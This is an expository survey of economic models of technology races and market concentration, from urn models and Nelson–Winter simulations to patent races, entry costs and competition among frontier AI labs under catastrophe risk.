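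People often cite the contest between two videotape formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, as a victory for the worse technology. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the two were technically very similar, but VHS used a larger cassette that allowed longer recordings. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before VHS went on sale there in 1977, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

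The videotape case is a problem for any model in which an early lead nearly always decides the winner. But VHS went on to dominate the market, so the case doesn't show that feedback allows several winners. The critics mainly dispute which technology wins, and a market where the best one always won could be just as concentrated.

### Why a market may not tip fully

Simulations with strong feedback and nothing to limit it tend to produce a single winner. Tucci (2006), in *Evolutionary Socioeconomics*, simulated two firms whose bank bases its lending on their previous profits. In every case one firm took the whole market. Neither firm could run out of capacity, and customers had no individual tastes. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that in reality monopolies are usually weaker than in urn models and there is often more than one very large player.

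A limit on capacity can produce a few large contestants. Suppose γ is 2 and no contestant can serve more than 40 percent of new customers. Once the leader reaches that limit, the customers it turns away choose among the others. The same feedback then favours one of those until it reaches the limit too, and a third contestant gets the remaining 20 percent. The long-run shares are 40, 40 and 20 percent, with an HHI of 0.36 and an effective number of 2.8. This happens without an exit rule or any difference in quality. The limit has to last, however, because a leader that can add capacity as fast as customers arrive can still take nearly everything.

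Natural resources can act as such a limit. *FTT:Power* (Mercure, 2012) simulates the world's power sector, where technologies become cheaper as companies build more of them. The model counters this feedback with limits imposed by electricity grids and with costs that depend on the remaining natural resources. Costs also vary from place to place, so a technology that is more expensive on average can still be the cheapest choice for some projects.

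Varied tastes may only delay tipping. In Arthur's model, if it took a lead of 20 instead of ten to outweigh people's preferences, lock-in would take 400 adopters on average instead of 100. It would still happen, because preferences have a fixed strength while the benefit of popularity grows without limit. Arthur (1983) explains in an earlier version of the argument, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption level off.

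Tastes also prevent a complete monopoly if some customers ignore popularity altogether. Suppose two contestants compete with γ = 2, and a fraction h of customers follow their own taste, with half preferring each contestant. If h is below one half, the leader's long-run share is ½ + √(¼ − h/2), and the HHI is 1 − h.

| Customers who follow their own taste | Leader's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
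| 10% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 89% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 72% | 0.60 |
| 50% or more | 50% | 0.50 |

A small group of independent customers therefore keeps the loser in the market without making it a serious rival. With five contestants and 20 percent of customers choosing by their own taste, again split evenly, the leader holds about 83 percent and the others about 4 percent each.

Several large contestants are more likely to survive if customers fall into groups with different needs, because each group can tip toward a different one. Arthur gives the example of cotton spinning, where two kinds of machine shared the market up to the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient, but it worked well with fewer grades of cotton than the mule. Manufacturers had access to different qualities of cotton, so both machines kept their buyers.

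## Innovation, imitation and restraint in simulated industries

Models of random growth show that luck can concentrate a market, but they do not explain where the luck comes from. In the industries that the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter simulated in 1978, it comes from research, which firms pay for without knowing whether it will lead to a better way to produce. Market concentration then depends on how large the improvements are, how quickly rivals copy them and how far a successful firm chooses to expand.

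### How the model works

The firms all make the same product and compete by lowering their costs. Winter (1983), in *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes*, gives equations and numbers for a later version of the model, which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 1984. Each period is a quarter of a year and has seven steps:

1. Each firm produces as much as it can. Its output is A × K, where K is its capital, such as machines, and A is its productivity, meaning output per unit of capital.
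2. Total output sets the price. In Winter's version customers spend 64 a quarter in total, so the price is 64 divided by total output, up to a ceiling of 1.20.
3. Each firm earns a profit per unit of capital of P × A − c − r, where P is the price, c is the cost of production and r is spending on research.
4. Research may succeed. Firms divide their spending between innovation, which looks for new techniques, and imitation, which copies a rival's. The chance of success at either is proportional to the amount the firm spends on it.
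5. The firm keeps the best of its current technique, any new one and any copied one.
6. The firm compares its mark-up (price divided by production cost) with a target that rises with its market share. If the mark-up is above the target, it expands as far as its profits and loans allow.
7. Firms leave if they shrink below a minimum size or keep making heavy losses.

In the simplest version, a successful imitator copies the best technique in the industry. Copying is less certain in Winter's version, where a new technique stays secret for two years on average. After that, an imitator is most likely to come across the techniques that rivals use most widely.

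Suppose the firms own 400 units of capital, and each unit produces 0.16 and costs 0.16 a quarter. Total output is 64, the price is 1, and every firm breaks even before paying for research. A small firm then finds a technique that is 20 percent more productive and earns 0.192 per unit of capital. After paying 0.16 for production and 0.007 for research, it has 0.025 left. Winter lets a profitable firm borrow twice its profit, so the small firm can grow by 7.5 percent a quarter and double in size in about two and a half years.

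This growth hurts the firm's rivals by lowering the price. When the firm has 100 units of capital and they have 300, total output is 67.2 and the price has fallen to 0.95. At that price, any rival still using the old technique loses money even if it does no research, and it can't afford to replace all its worn-out machines.

### Why size helps when research has no economies of scale

A large firm in this model is no better at research than several small firms with the same total capital. In one of Winter's settings, a firm with 40 units of capital makes a discovery about once every five years and a firm with 80 units about once every two and a half, so two firms of 40 units together make as many discoveries as one firm of 80.

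But the large firm can use each discovery on all 80 units, and it also stays more up to date. Suppose each discovery raises a firm's productivity to the limit that outside science allows at that moment, and that this limit grows by 4 percent a year. The smaller firm's technique is then five years old on average and roughly 20 percent behind the limit, while the larger firm's is two and a half years old and roughly 10 percent behind. The larger firm is therefore usually more productive, even though both spend the same fraction of their sales on research.

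A lucky firm therefore grows, and its size makes further discoveries more frequent and more valuable. This positive feedback arises because a firm can apply a technique to any amount of capital without paying for the discovery again. The model contains no rule that directly favours large firms.

### The 1978 experiment

The early experiments started from artificial positions, such as sixteen identical firms, and allowed no new firms to enter. Because the firms began with equal shares, concentration could at first only rise, so the useful comparison is how much it rose under different conditions.

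Nelson and Winter found that three conditions had a significant effect on market concentration: the growth rate of potential productivity (which they called latent productivity), how effectively firms could imitate, and how far firms held back investment when they thought they had market power.

When potential productivity grows faster, each discovery gives a firm a larger lead over its rivals. If science advances by 2 percent a year, a technique five years newer than the rivals' gives a lead of about 10 percent. At 6 percent a year, the lead is about 34 percent, which brings in more profit to pay for expansion. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, likewise report that industries with rapid technological change tend to become more concentrated than slower ones.

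Easy imitation limits concentration because it shortens the time a firm has to exploit its lead. The small firm in the example above needed two and a half years to double, so it would need at least seven years to grow from 5 percent of the market to 40 percent. If rivals copy its technique after three years, its extra profit disappears while it is still a medium-sized firm.

### Restraint leaves room for rivals

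A firm with lower costs than its rivals can keep building capacity until the price falls too low for them to survive. It may prefer to stop earlier, because each extra unit it sells lowers the price of all its other units, and this loss grows with its market share. Restraint here means holding back to protect profit, and it keeps the price higher.

Nelson and Winter's earlier work used a target mark-up named after the economist Augustin Cournot, in which each firm assumes that its rivals will not change their output. If customers spend a fixed total, as in the example above, and s is the firm's market share, the target is

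1 / (1 − s)

Winter chose a more aggressive target for the later model. It assumes that small rivals will produce more if the large firm lets the price rise, so there is less to gain from holding back. With Winter's numbers it works out at

(3 − 2s) / (3 − 3s)

These formulas determine the market share at which a leader stops growing. If its many small rivals just cover their production costs, a leader that is 20 percent more productive has a mark-up of 1.2. The Cournot target reaches 1.2 at a market share of 17 percent, and Winter's reaches it at 38 percent. A firm with no restraint has a target of 1 at any size, so it expands until the rivals are gone.

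| Leader's productivity advantage | Share under the Cournot target | Share under Winter's target | Share with no restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 23% | 100% |
| 20% | 17% | 38% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% | 100% |

Under the Cournot target, the market has room for six equal firms with the 20 percent advantage. Under Winter's target, it has room for only two full-size firms and part of a third. With no restraint, the first firm to gain the advantage can take the whole market, provided no other firm copies or overtakes it. The technology is the same in all three cases, so changing only the investment rule can move a simulation from several large firms to one.

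Restraint also keeps the price high, which gives smaller firms more time in which they can afford research, and one of them may make the next discovery. But customers pay higher prices to keep these firms in business. Six equal firms following the Cournot target would charge 20 percent above production cost, while a leader with no restraint would at first have to charge less than that to drive the others out.

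### Innovators against imitators

Imitation slows a leader down and can also be a way to win. In 1982 Nelson and Winter used the model to pit a group of identical innovators against a group of identical imitators. The innovators do not necessarily win, because they pay for discoveries that imitators get more cheaply.

In Winter's figures, the first firm in the industry spends about 3 percent of its sales on innovation. If potential productivity grows by 4 percent a year, an innovator that keeps up with it needs to stay about nine months ahead of an imitator to earn that money back. Two years of secrecy would be more than enough. But innovators don't keep up automatically, and one that goes ten years without a discovery has spent the 3 percent every year with no return.

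The contest also depends on the technological regime, meaning the conditions under which firms get new knowledge, such as its source and how easy it is to copy. Nelson and Winter compared two regimes. In one, the science-based regime, firms draw on outside knowledge, and a discovery completely replaces the old technique. A firm that spends little falls behind only by a limited amount, because its next discovery brings it up to date. If one firm's techniques are typically five years old and another's two and a half, the gap between them stays near 10 percent.

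In a cumulative regime, each firm improves its own technique at a rate proportional to its research effort. If two firms start with equal productivity and one improves by 4 percent a year while the other improves by 2 percent, the first will be about 62 percent more productive after 25 years. The slower firm can then close the gap only by imitation. Difficult imitation therefore concentrates a cumulative industry much more than a science-based one.

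### Entry and Winter's two regimes

The early models fixed the number of firms, so a leader never faced newcomers. Winter's later version added them, along with the birth of the industry. In it, people outside the industry occasionally invent a technique or work out how to copy an existing one, and they enter if the current price would make that technique profitable enough.

Winter ran this model twice, with settings based on two accounts of innovation by the economist Joseph Schumpeter. The "entrepreneurial regime" follows Schumpeter's early writing, in which individual entrepreneurs found new firms to exploit their ideas. The "routinized regime" follows his later writing, in which the research laboratories of large companies do most of the innovating.

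The two runs started with the same founding firm. They also had the same expected number of outsiders with a new technique, one every five years. The settings differed in two ways:

- Innovation spending by established firms was ten times as productive in the routinized regime. A firm with 40 units of capital and the founder's policy could expect a discovery every five years there, compared with every 50 years in the entrepreneurial regime.
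- In the entrepreneurial regime, a new technique replaced the old one completely. In the routinized regime it was a compromise between the two, so a newcomer had to combine its one good idea with ordinary public knowledge, while established firms could build on years of improvements.

| After 40 years | Entrepreneurial | Routinized |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 14 | 8 |
| Largest market share | 16% | 39% |
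| Four-firm concentration ratio | 52% | 84% |
| Effective number of firms | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Average age of the three largest firms | 15 years | 32 years |
| Average productivity | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Price | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The routinized industry ended with a few dominant firms. The last newcomer with an innovation of its own arrived after only nine years, and two of the three largest firms at the end had entered in the industry's first five years. Research grew to 4.4 percent of sales, though the third-largest firm did none.

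Customers did better in the more concentrated industry, where the price was a fifth lower. That industry charged roughly 11 percent more than its average production cost, compared with about 1 percent in the entrepreneurial industry, but its much higher productivity more than offset the larger markup. A researcher who judged the two by HHI alone would have wrongly concluded that the entrepreneurial industry was better for customers.

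The entrepreneurial industry was concentrated for a time. A firm that entered in year 20 with a superior technique had more than half of the market by about year 30. That share alone implies an HHI above 0.25 and an effective number of firms below four, fewer than in the routinized industry at the end. Imitators, especially those that spent little on research, then reduced the firm's share to 16 percent.

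The lead may have been about to change again when the run stopped. The third-largest firm had entered within the last two years, and its secret technique was 28 percent more productive than the leader's. By the formula above, a firm with that advantage could grow to about 46 percent of the market under Winter's investment rule if its rivals just broke even.

Concentration in the entrepreneurial regime therefore rises and falls, and the final figures depend on when the simulation ends. Winter offered the two runs as illustrations, not as an experiment. With only one run of each regime, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between 10.3 and 4.4 came from the settings rather than luck.

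### What customers want

A larger experiment confirms Winter's contrast between the regimes, but only for some kinds of customers. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Izquierdo, in *Industry Dynamics, Technological Regimes and the Role of Demand*, simulated firms whose products differ in performance as well as price. They ran each of 486 combinations of settings 1,000 times, for 30,000 periods.

Customers gradually move towards firms that offer a better combination of performance and price. A parameter α sets how much weight they give to price, and performance gets the remaining weight, 1 − α. Firms spend part of their profits on research, which improves performance but does not reduce costs. The model also has its own form of restraint, because a firm's price is

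price = (1 + s) × unit cost

A firm with half the market charges 50 percent above cost, while a very small firm charges barely more than cost, so the large firm needs a better product to keep its customers. If it faces many small rivals with the same unit cost, it needs a performance advantage of about s × α / (1 − α).

| Weight on price (α) | Advantage needed to hold half of the market |
|---|---|
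| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 450% |

In the simulations, when customers care mostly about performance (α = 0.1), the average HHI is above 0.75 in most settings, and fewer than ten firms survive. Of these runs, 18,000 combined high barriers to entry with plentiful opportunities for innovation, and the founding firm survived and dominated in all of them. When customers care mostly about price (α = 0.9), the average HHI is below 0.1 in nearly all settings, and there are usually more than 50 firms.

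The technological regime matters most between these extremes. At α = 0.5, the average HHI is about 0.72 in the routinized regime and about 0.1 in the entrepreneurial regime. Greater opportunities for innovation raise concentration in both regimes, as in Nelson and Winter's experiment, but it never becomes high in the entrepreneurial regime.

The same regime is more concentrated in these results as in Winter's, but the routinized industry is much more concentrated here. Winter's had several large firms and an effective number of firms of 4.4, whereas an HHI of 0.72 gives an effective number of only 1.4. About four firms survive, but the leader has more than 80 percent of the market on average, so the industry is close to having a single winner.

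Different research budgets probably explain much of this. In Winter's model, a firm with twice the capital spends twice as much on research, if both firms follow the same policy. In the model by Almudi and colleagues, a firm with twice the market share sells twice as much and earns twice the profit on each unit, so its research budget is four times as large if it spends the same fraction of its profits on research. Its product improves in proportion to that budget, with no outside limit set by science. A large firm can therefore pull away from its rivals much faster.

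Price competition also affects concentration differently in the two models, because research achieves different things. Winter's firms all sell the same product, so customers compare only prices. Innovation lowers a firm's production costs, so price competition rewards innovators, and the routinized industry became concentrated. In the newer model, innovators get a better product but higher costs. Customers who want a low price go to smaller firms that have copied most of the improvement, which makes the market less concentrated.

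So neither result shows whether price-conscious customers favour many firms or few. A researcher simulating a technology race has to decide first whether progress mainly lowers costs or raises quality. If it does both, the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

### When a large gap makes imitation harder

In both of these models a firm that is far behind has the most to gain from imitation. Mellacher (2021), in *Growth, Concentration and Inequality in a Unified Schumpeter Mark I + II model*, adds the possibility that it is also the least able to imitate. A firm's chance of copying the most productive technique in its industry in a given period is

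1 − exp(−0.3 × L / (1 + d × gap))

where L is the number of workers assigned to imitation, gap is the difference between the best firm's productivity and its own, and d is a penalty for distance. Mellacher compares penalties of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, with 50 runs for each combination of settings.

With no penalty, one person imitating has a 26 percent chance of success however far behind they are. When the gap is ten times firms' starting productivity, a penalty of 0.1 reduces that chance to 14 percent, and a penalty of 0.5 to 5 percent. A company with ten people working on imitation would still have a 39 percent chance at the highest penalty. Established firms can therefore keep up long after entry has become very hard for an individual entrepreneur.

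The three models make different assumptions about what happens as a gap widens:

| Model | Effect of a wider gap on a follower with the same research budget |
|---|---|
| Winter | The chance of copying a given technique stays the same, and success closes the whole gap to it |
| Almudi and colleagues | Each unit of research spending improves the follower's product faster |
| Mellacher | Success closes the whole gap, but its chance falls |

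In Mellacher's model, the expected amount of catching up per period is the chance that imitation succeeds multiplied by the productivity gap. This amount rises as the gap widens but levels off, and with a penalty of 0.5 it never exceeds 0.6 units of productivity for each person working on imitation. The leader's gains have no such limit, because each innovation raises productivity by a percentage, which amounts to more units as productivity grows. If progress continues for long enough, imitation alone can't keep a small follower in the race.

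Mellacher cites evidence that knowledge spreads less easily between firms with very different technologies, which gives some support for a penalty on imitation between them. The model's use of the absolute gap to measure distance is more questionable. A follower that is always 10 percent behind has a gap of 1 when the leader's productivity is 10 and a gap of 10 when it is 100, so imitation gets harder even though the follower's relative position has not changed. A penalty based on the percentage gap would not have this effect, though the effect may be realistic for technologies that become more complex as they improve.

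Restraint is also weaker in this model. Firms start from the Cournot rule, but a firm that expects a profit above 20 percent of its wage bill produces more, because high profits would attract imitators. This limits how much a leader's restraint protects its rivals. If the leader charges about 20 percent above its own costs, a rival with less than about 83 percent of the leader's productivity can't cover its wages.

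In new industries, the number of firms rises at first and later falls, whatever the penalty. In Mellacher's model, entrepreneurs can easily copy the founder early on, but established firms gradually come to do most of the innovating. Winter's routinized regime also shut out newcomers as techniques advanced, but the researcher chose that regime at the start. Mellacher argues that harder imitation can explain why market concentration has increased and fewer new businesses have appeared since the 1980s.

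Entrepreneurs who can no longer enter an old industry may be able to found a new one, if basic research has created the opportunity. Mellacher tests this by raising the number of possible industries from 25 to 100 after 1,000 periods in some simulations but not in others. Households divide their spending equally among all active industries, so each new industry takes sales from the old ones. A new industry's technology is also still easy to copy. New industries can therefore reduce concentration across the economy until they mature and their technology also becomes hard to copy.

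## Strategic investment, entry costs and giving up

Firms in Nelson and Winter's simulations follow fixed investment rules, so a firm that can never catch up keeps paying for research until its losses force it out. A firm that looked ahead would leave earlier or never enter. Economists model this foresight with game theory, in which each contestant decides how much to spend and whether to stay by working out what its rivals are likely to do.

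### A race for one prize

The simplest patent race has a single prize, which goes to whoever makes the discovery first. Discoveries arrive at random, at a rate λ that differs between contestants, and

chance that contestant i wins = λ_i / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_N)

If two labs have discovery rates of 0.3 and 0.2 a year, the first discovery comes after two years on average, and the faster lab makes it 60 percent of the time. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces this approach to the economists Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980).

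If each contestant's discovery rate is proportional to the money it invests at the start, its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) explains that if the contestants are also patient, the race is equivalent to a Tullock contest, the standard economic model of rivals spending money to win a favour. With N equal contestants and a prize worth V, each spends V(N − 1)/N² and expects a profit of V/N². Together, two contestants spend half the value of the prize, and five spend 80 percent.

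Foresight matters more when the contestants are unequal, for example when two have the same research costs and a third pays more for the same discovery rate.

| Third contestant's research cost, relative to its rivals' | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Equal | 33% |
| 1.25 times | 23% |
| 1.5 times | 14% |
| 2 times or more | Does not take part |

If a fixed rule made all three contestants spend the same amount, the one with double the costs would win 20 percent of the runs. A contestant that looks ahead stays out because it could not make a profit given what its rivals spend.

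Concentration also depends on the order of moves. When many equal contestants invest one after another, each seeing what the earlier ones spent, the first accounts for about half of all spending. The formula in *Optimal Sequential Contests* gives an HHI of about one third for spending, so the race is as concentrated as one with three equal contestants, even though many more take part. These figures describe the odds before the discovery, after which one contestant has the whole prize.

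### Small leads and early exits

In these models, past research does not improve a contestant's present chances, so nobody can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let the discovery rate rise with experience. They consider a prize that is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two, and give one firm a small head start. The follower drops out immediately, for the following reasons:

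1. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable only after a firm has built up enough experience.
2. The leader will be the first to reach the point where research pays even with a rival in the race. From then on, it will certainly stay.
3. The follower, still short of that point, would then have to leave.
4. Since it can foresee this, the follower leaves now and saves the money.

A head start of a single day is enough to keep the follower out, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's. An observer would see a monopoly from the beginning. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reach a similar result for two players racing to a finishing line, where the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

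The result depends on the follower having no way to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues make overtaking possible by dividing the research into two stages, so that a firm with less experience can still complete the first stage before its rival. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each stage has a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, second-stage research costs 5 a year and the discount rate is 5 percent. A firm alone in the second stage can expect to make

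(0.2 × 100 − 5) / (0.05 + 0.2) = 60

and a firm that shares the second stage with a rival can expect 15 / (0.05 + 0.4) = 33. Finishing the first stage is therefore worth much less to a firm whose rival has already done so. The outcome depends on how much first-stage research costs.

| Cost of first-stage research per year | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 6.7 | Both continue until one wins the prize |
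| 6.7 to 12 | Both compete until one finishes the first stage, then the other leaves |
| Above 12 | Neither starts |

Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. Fudenberg and colleagues find that as this delay approaches zero, the follower again drops out at the start.

### Close rivals try hardest

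Contestants can also adjust how hard they work. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage race.

A small example shows how large these differences can be. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a prize worth 1. A firm that works at a discovery rate of x pays x²/2 a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Solving backwards from the finish gives these discovery rates:

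| Position | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Level, two breakthroughs to go | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| One firm ahead by a breakthrough | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Level, one breakthrough to go | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The follower slows down because its next breakthrough would only bring it level, while the leader's next one would win the prize. One breakthrough therefore raises the leader's chance of winning from 50 to 83 percent. This positive feedback comes entirely from the firms' choices, since the leader is no better at research. The follower stays in the race only because a little research costs almost nothing in this example. If the follower also had to pay for a laboratory every year, it might leave.

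Many technology races have no end point. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which two firms can keep cutting their costs indefinitely. A firm that is behind must catch up before it can take the lead. In most of the paper's cases, firms have the strongest incentive to innovate when they are level, because they want to escape competition with an equal.

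Suppose two firms sell identical products and each innovation cuts a firm's costs by 20 percent. Level firms compete the price down to cost and earn no profit. A firm one step ahead keeps 20 percent of sales as profit, a firm two steps ahead keeps 36 percent, and a firm three steps ahead keeps 49 percent. The successive gains are 20, 16 and 13 percentage points, so the step that breaks a tie is worth the most. The incentive to break a tie is weaker if the products differ, because level firms still earn a profit.

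When two firms sell identical products, the cheaper one makes every sale. The HHI is therefore 1 when one firm is ahead and 0.5 when they are level, but a monopoly may not last, because the follower can catch up. Imitation brings firms level more often. Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation therefore usually speeds up innovation, but a lot of it removes the reward for innovating and eventually stops progress. In Winter's simulations, where research budgets follow a rule, imitation cannot spur a leader to innovate in this way.

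### How entry costs limit the number of firms

The number of survivors also depends on what it costs to take part. Take a market where customers spend a total of S and N identical firms follow the Cournot rule that Nelson and Winter used. Each firm sells S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of its sales as profit, which gives it S/N². If entry costs F, firms can cover that cost as long as

N ≤ √(S/F)

With S = 100, the market has room for five firms if entry costs 4 and for two if it costs 25. The patent race above follows the same rule, because each contestant expects to make V/N².

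Because of the square root, a market must be four times as large to support twice as many firms. The result also depends on how firms behave after they enter. If two firms with identical products would cut their prices to the cost of production, the second could never recover its entry cost, so even an enormous market would have only one firm.

The economist John Sutton distinguished entry costs that are fixed by technology, such as the cost of a minimum-sized factory, from those that firms choose, such as research and advertising. In a larger market, a better product brings in more money, so firms spend more to improve theirs, and newcomers have to match that spending. The cost of competing then rises with the size of the market, which can stay concentrated however large it becomes.

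| Total sales | Entry cost always 4 | Entry cost always 25 | Entry cost 4% of total sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 firms | 2 firms | 5 firms |
| 400 | 10 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
| 1,600 | 20 firms | 8 firms | 5 firms |

The last column may look contrived, but firms can produce it by choosing their research budgets freely. Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, study firms that spend on research to lower their costs and on advertising to attract customers. If firms enter until there is no profit left,

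HHI = ε × (research + advertising, as a fraction of sales)

where ε measures how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose ε is 1, firms don't advertise, and a 1 percent increase in a firm's research budget lowers its production cost by 0.25 percent. In the version of the model without spillovers between firms, each firm then spends 20 percent of its sales on research. The HHI is 0.20, so there are five firms, and the size of the market does not enter the calculation at all.

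*Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews research on this "bounds" approach, which predicts a lower bound on concentration instead of an exact level. *The Biotechnology Sector* applies the approach to genetically modified crops and other biotechnology. It warns that a correlation between research spending and concentration does not show that one causes the other, because both result from the same underlying conditions.

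In a simulated AI race, how training costs change as sales grow may matter more than the starting entry cost. Growing sales make room for more developers if a competitive model always costs about the same to train, but not if the leaders keep raising their training budgets in line with sales.

### When the same numbers support several outcomes

These formulas describe a market that has settled down, whereas models in the tradition of Ericson and Pakes track firms as they enter, invest, fall behind and leave. A firm's position might be its product quality, and investing raises its chance of moving up a level. Each period, the firm compares its expected future profits with what it would get by closing down, while potential entrants compare theirs with the cost of entry.

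The researcher usually solves the model by iteration. The computer guesses what each position is worth, works out the firms' best choices, recalculates the values from those choices, and repeats until the values stop changing. The researcher can then simulate the market many times with firms following these choices. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) notes that the values may never stop changing, that several equilibria may exist, and that a small change in profits can lead to a very different equilibrium.

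Several equilibria can arise even in a simple market. Suppose two identical firms, A and B, decide simultaneously whether to stay. A firm that stays alone earns 5, two that stay lose 2 each, and a firm that leaves earns nothing. Each firm should therefore stay only if it expects the other to leave. In one equilibrium only A stays, and in another only B does. In a third, each firm stays with probability 5/7, which makes the other's expected profit zero whether it stays or leaves. Both firms then stay 51 percent of the time, only one stays 41 percent of the time, and both leave 8 percent of the time.

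Running the simulation more times cannot show which of the three equilibria to expect, because the profits are the same in all of them. The result depends on what the firms believe about each other, and a computer may find only the equilibrium closest to its starting guess. Researchers can look for others by starting from different guesses, but may not find them all.

Abbring and colleagues narrow the possible equilibria by excluding those in which a firm implausibly leaves while a rival with worse technology stays. In their two-firm market, where firms choose whether to continue but not how much to invest, this leaves essentially one equilibrium. The restriction does not help with the example above, because neither firm is ahead.

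The choice of equilibrium can also determine how hard contestants race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that share the risk of a disaster. Each can race ahead or keep its capability within a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race when the risk is low, and racing is no longer an equilibrium when the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint can be equilibria, so firms could race in one simulation and hold back in another with the same risk.

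### A contest among frontier AI labs

A patent race gives the winner everything, but an AI company that arrives second can still have a valuable business. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, therefore divides each lab's reward into two parts. Every lab keeps a basic value B if there is no catastrophe, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. The chance of winning it depends on the month T in which each lab reaches the most advanced AI in the model:

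chance that lab i wins the prize = e^(−κT_i) / (e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N))

The parameter κ measures how much arriving first matters. At zero, the prize is a lottery, and at very high values, the first lab to arrive almost always wins. The main version of the model uses 0.075 a month, so each month of lead time multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

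| Lead over two level rivals | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 6 months | 44% |
| 12 months | 55% |
| 24 months | 75% |

The lab with a one-year lead is thus only slightly more likely to win than not. The model assumes that three racing labs each put half of their computing power into research, and it sets κ to the value that makes this their best choice, so κ is not estimated from real markets. This calculation fixes only the product of κ and the prize's share of the labs' total value, and the model sets that share at one half. If the prize made up nearly all of the total value, κ would be about half as large, and a one-year lead would give only a 44 percent chance of winning.

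The choice of κ strongly affects how much of its computing power each lab puts into research. Halving κ lowers the share from 50 percent to 8 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 95 percent, the most the model allows.

Adding labs has a similar effect. Two labs each devote 11 percent of their computing power to research, three devote 50 percent and four devote 95 percent. In the simple patent race, by contrast, each contestant spends less as rivals join. The results differ because a patent contestant pays for its own research, while these labs lose nothing by neglecting customers, since sales do not count in their payoffs. The labs' main reason to slow down is the risk of catastrophe, and each lab counts less of the risk it creates when there are more labs.

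The number of survivors is an assumption here. The prize is worth 3B, so when three labs finish, the winner has 4B and the other two have B each. Their shares of the total value are 67, 17 and 17 percent, which gives an HHI of 0.5 and an effective number of two labs. No lab leaves, and each chooses its research share once, so a lab cannot speed up when it falls behind.

Identical labs also finish together, so the one-year lead never occurs in the main results. A much larger lead appears when one lab slows down on its own. If it devotes only 0.06 percent of its computing power to research, the share that would be best for all three labs together, it takes 69 months to finish. Its rivals slow down a little but still finish in about 20 months. The formula gives the careful lab roughly a 1 percent chance of the prize. That lab has in effect given up the race to lead, though it keeps its basic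 value if there is no catastrophe.

### Competing on several skills

Labs don't all have to compete for the same customers. Raman and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, model developers that divide their investment among skills such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. A developer's reward is how often users would prefer its model to a rival's, averaged over rivals and skills, minus the cost of its investment. A developer in second place is still rewarded, because users can prefer its model to every rival's except the leader's.

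Developers with similar production methods tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise. In one example, two developers compete on two equally important skills, and each is four times as productive in a different one. Each invests only in its stronger skill, up to the point where the last unit just earns back its cost, because even the first unit in its weaker skill would earn back only half. Each model wins two thirds of the comparisons in its developer's stronger skill and one third in the other, so the two are tied overall.

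In Raman and colleagues' model, the gaps between developers shrink towards zero if further investment brings smaller and smaller gains and followers can still improve quickly in the skills where they are behind. Even large gaps close under these conditions, whereas in a patent race a large gap discourages the follower. This is partly because each developer maximises only its reward for the current period and the model has no entry cost or exit, so no developer ever decides that the race is hopeless.

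Data from LM Arena, a leaderboard where people compare the answers of two AI models, show a similar pattern. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53 percent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66 percent. Developers also improved more where they were further behind. A 10-point larger gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release.

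Usage spread across more models over roughly the same period. On OpenRouter, the effective number of models in use rose by a factor of 2.4 between January 2025 and August 2026, nearly as much as the effective number of developers did. Users still favoured strong models, and 70 percent of the tokens the researchers could match went to models within 150 points of the leader.

These trends fit a market where several good models share the customers, but as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that leaderboards caused this. Some OpenRouter traffic also comes from software that chooses a model automatically. It is hard to tell from the data whether developers can afford to stay in the market. A company could remain near the top of a leaderboard while losing more money every year, and a market model that doesn't allow companies to exit would not capture this.

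### Countries that fall behind

In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a country would leave an international AI race. In their model, two countries pay for research and sometimes make discoveries. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and has some chance of being transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Without an agreement, both countries may race to the end, or one may drop out for good once it falls too far behind.

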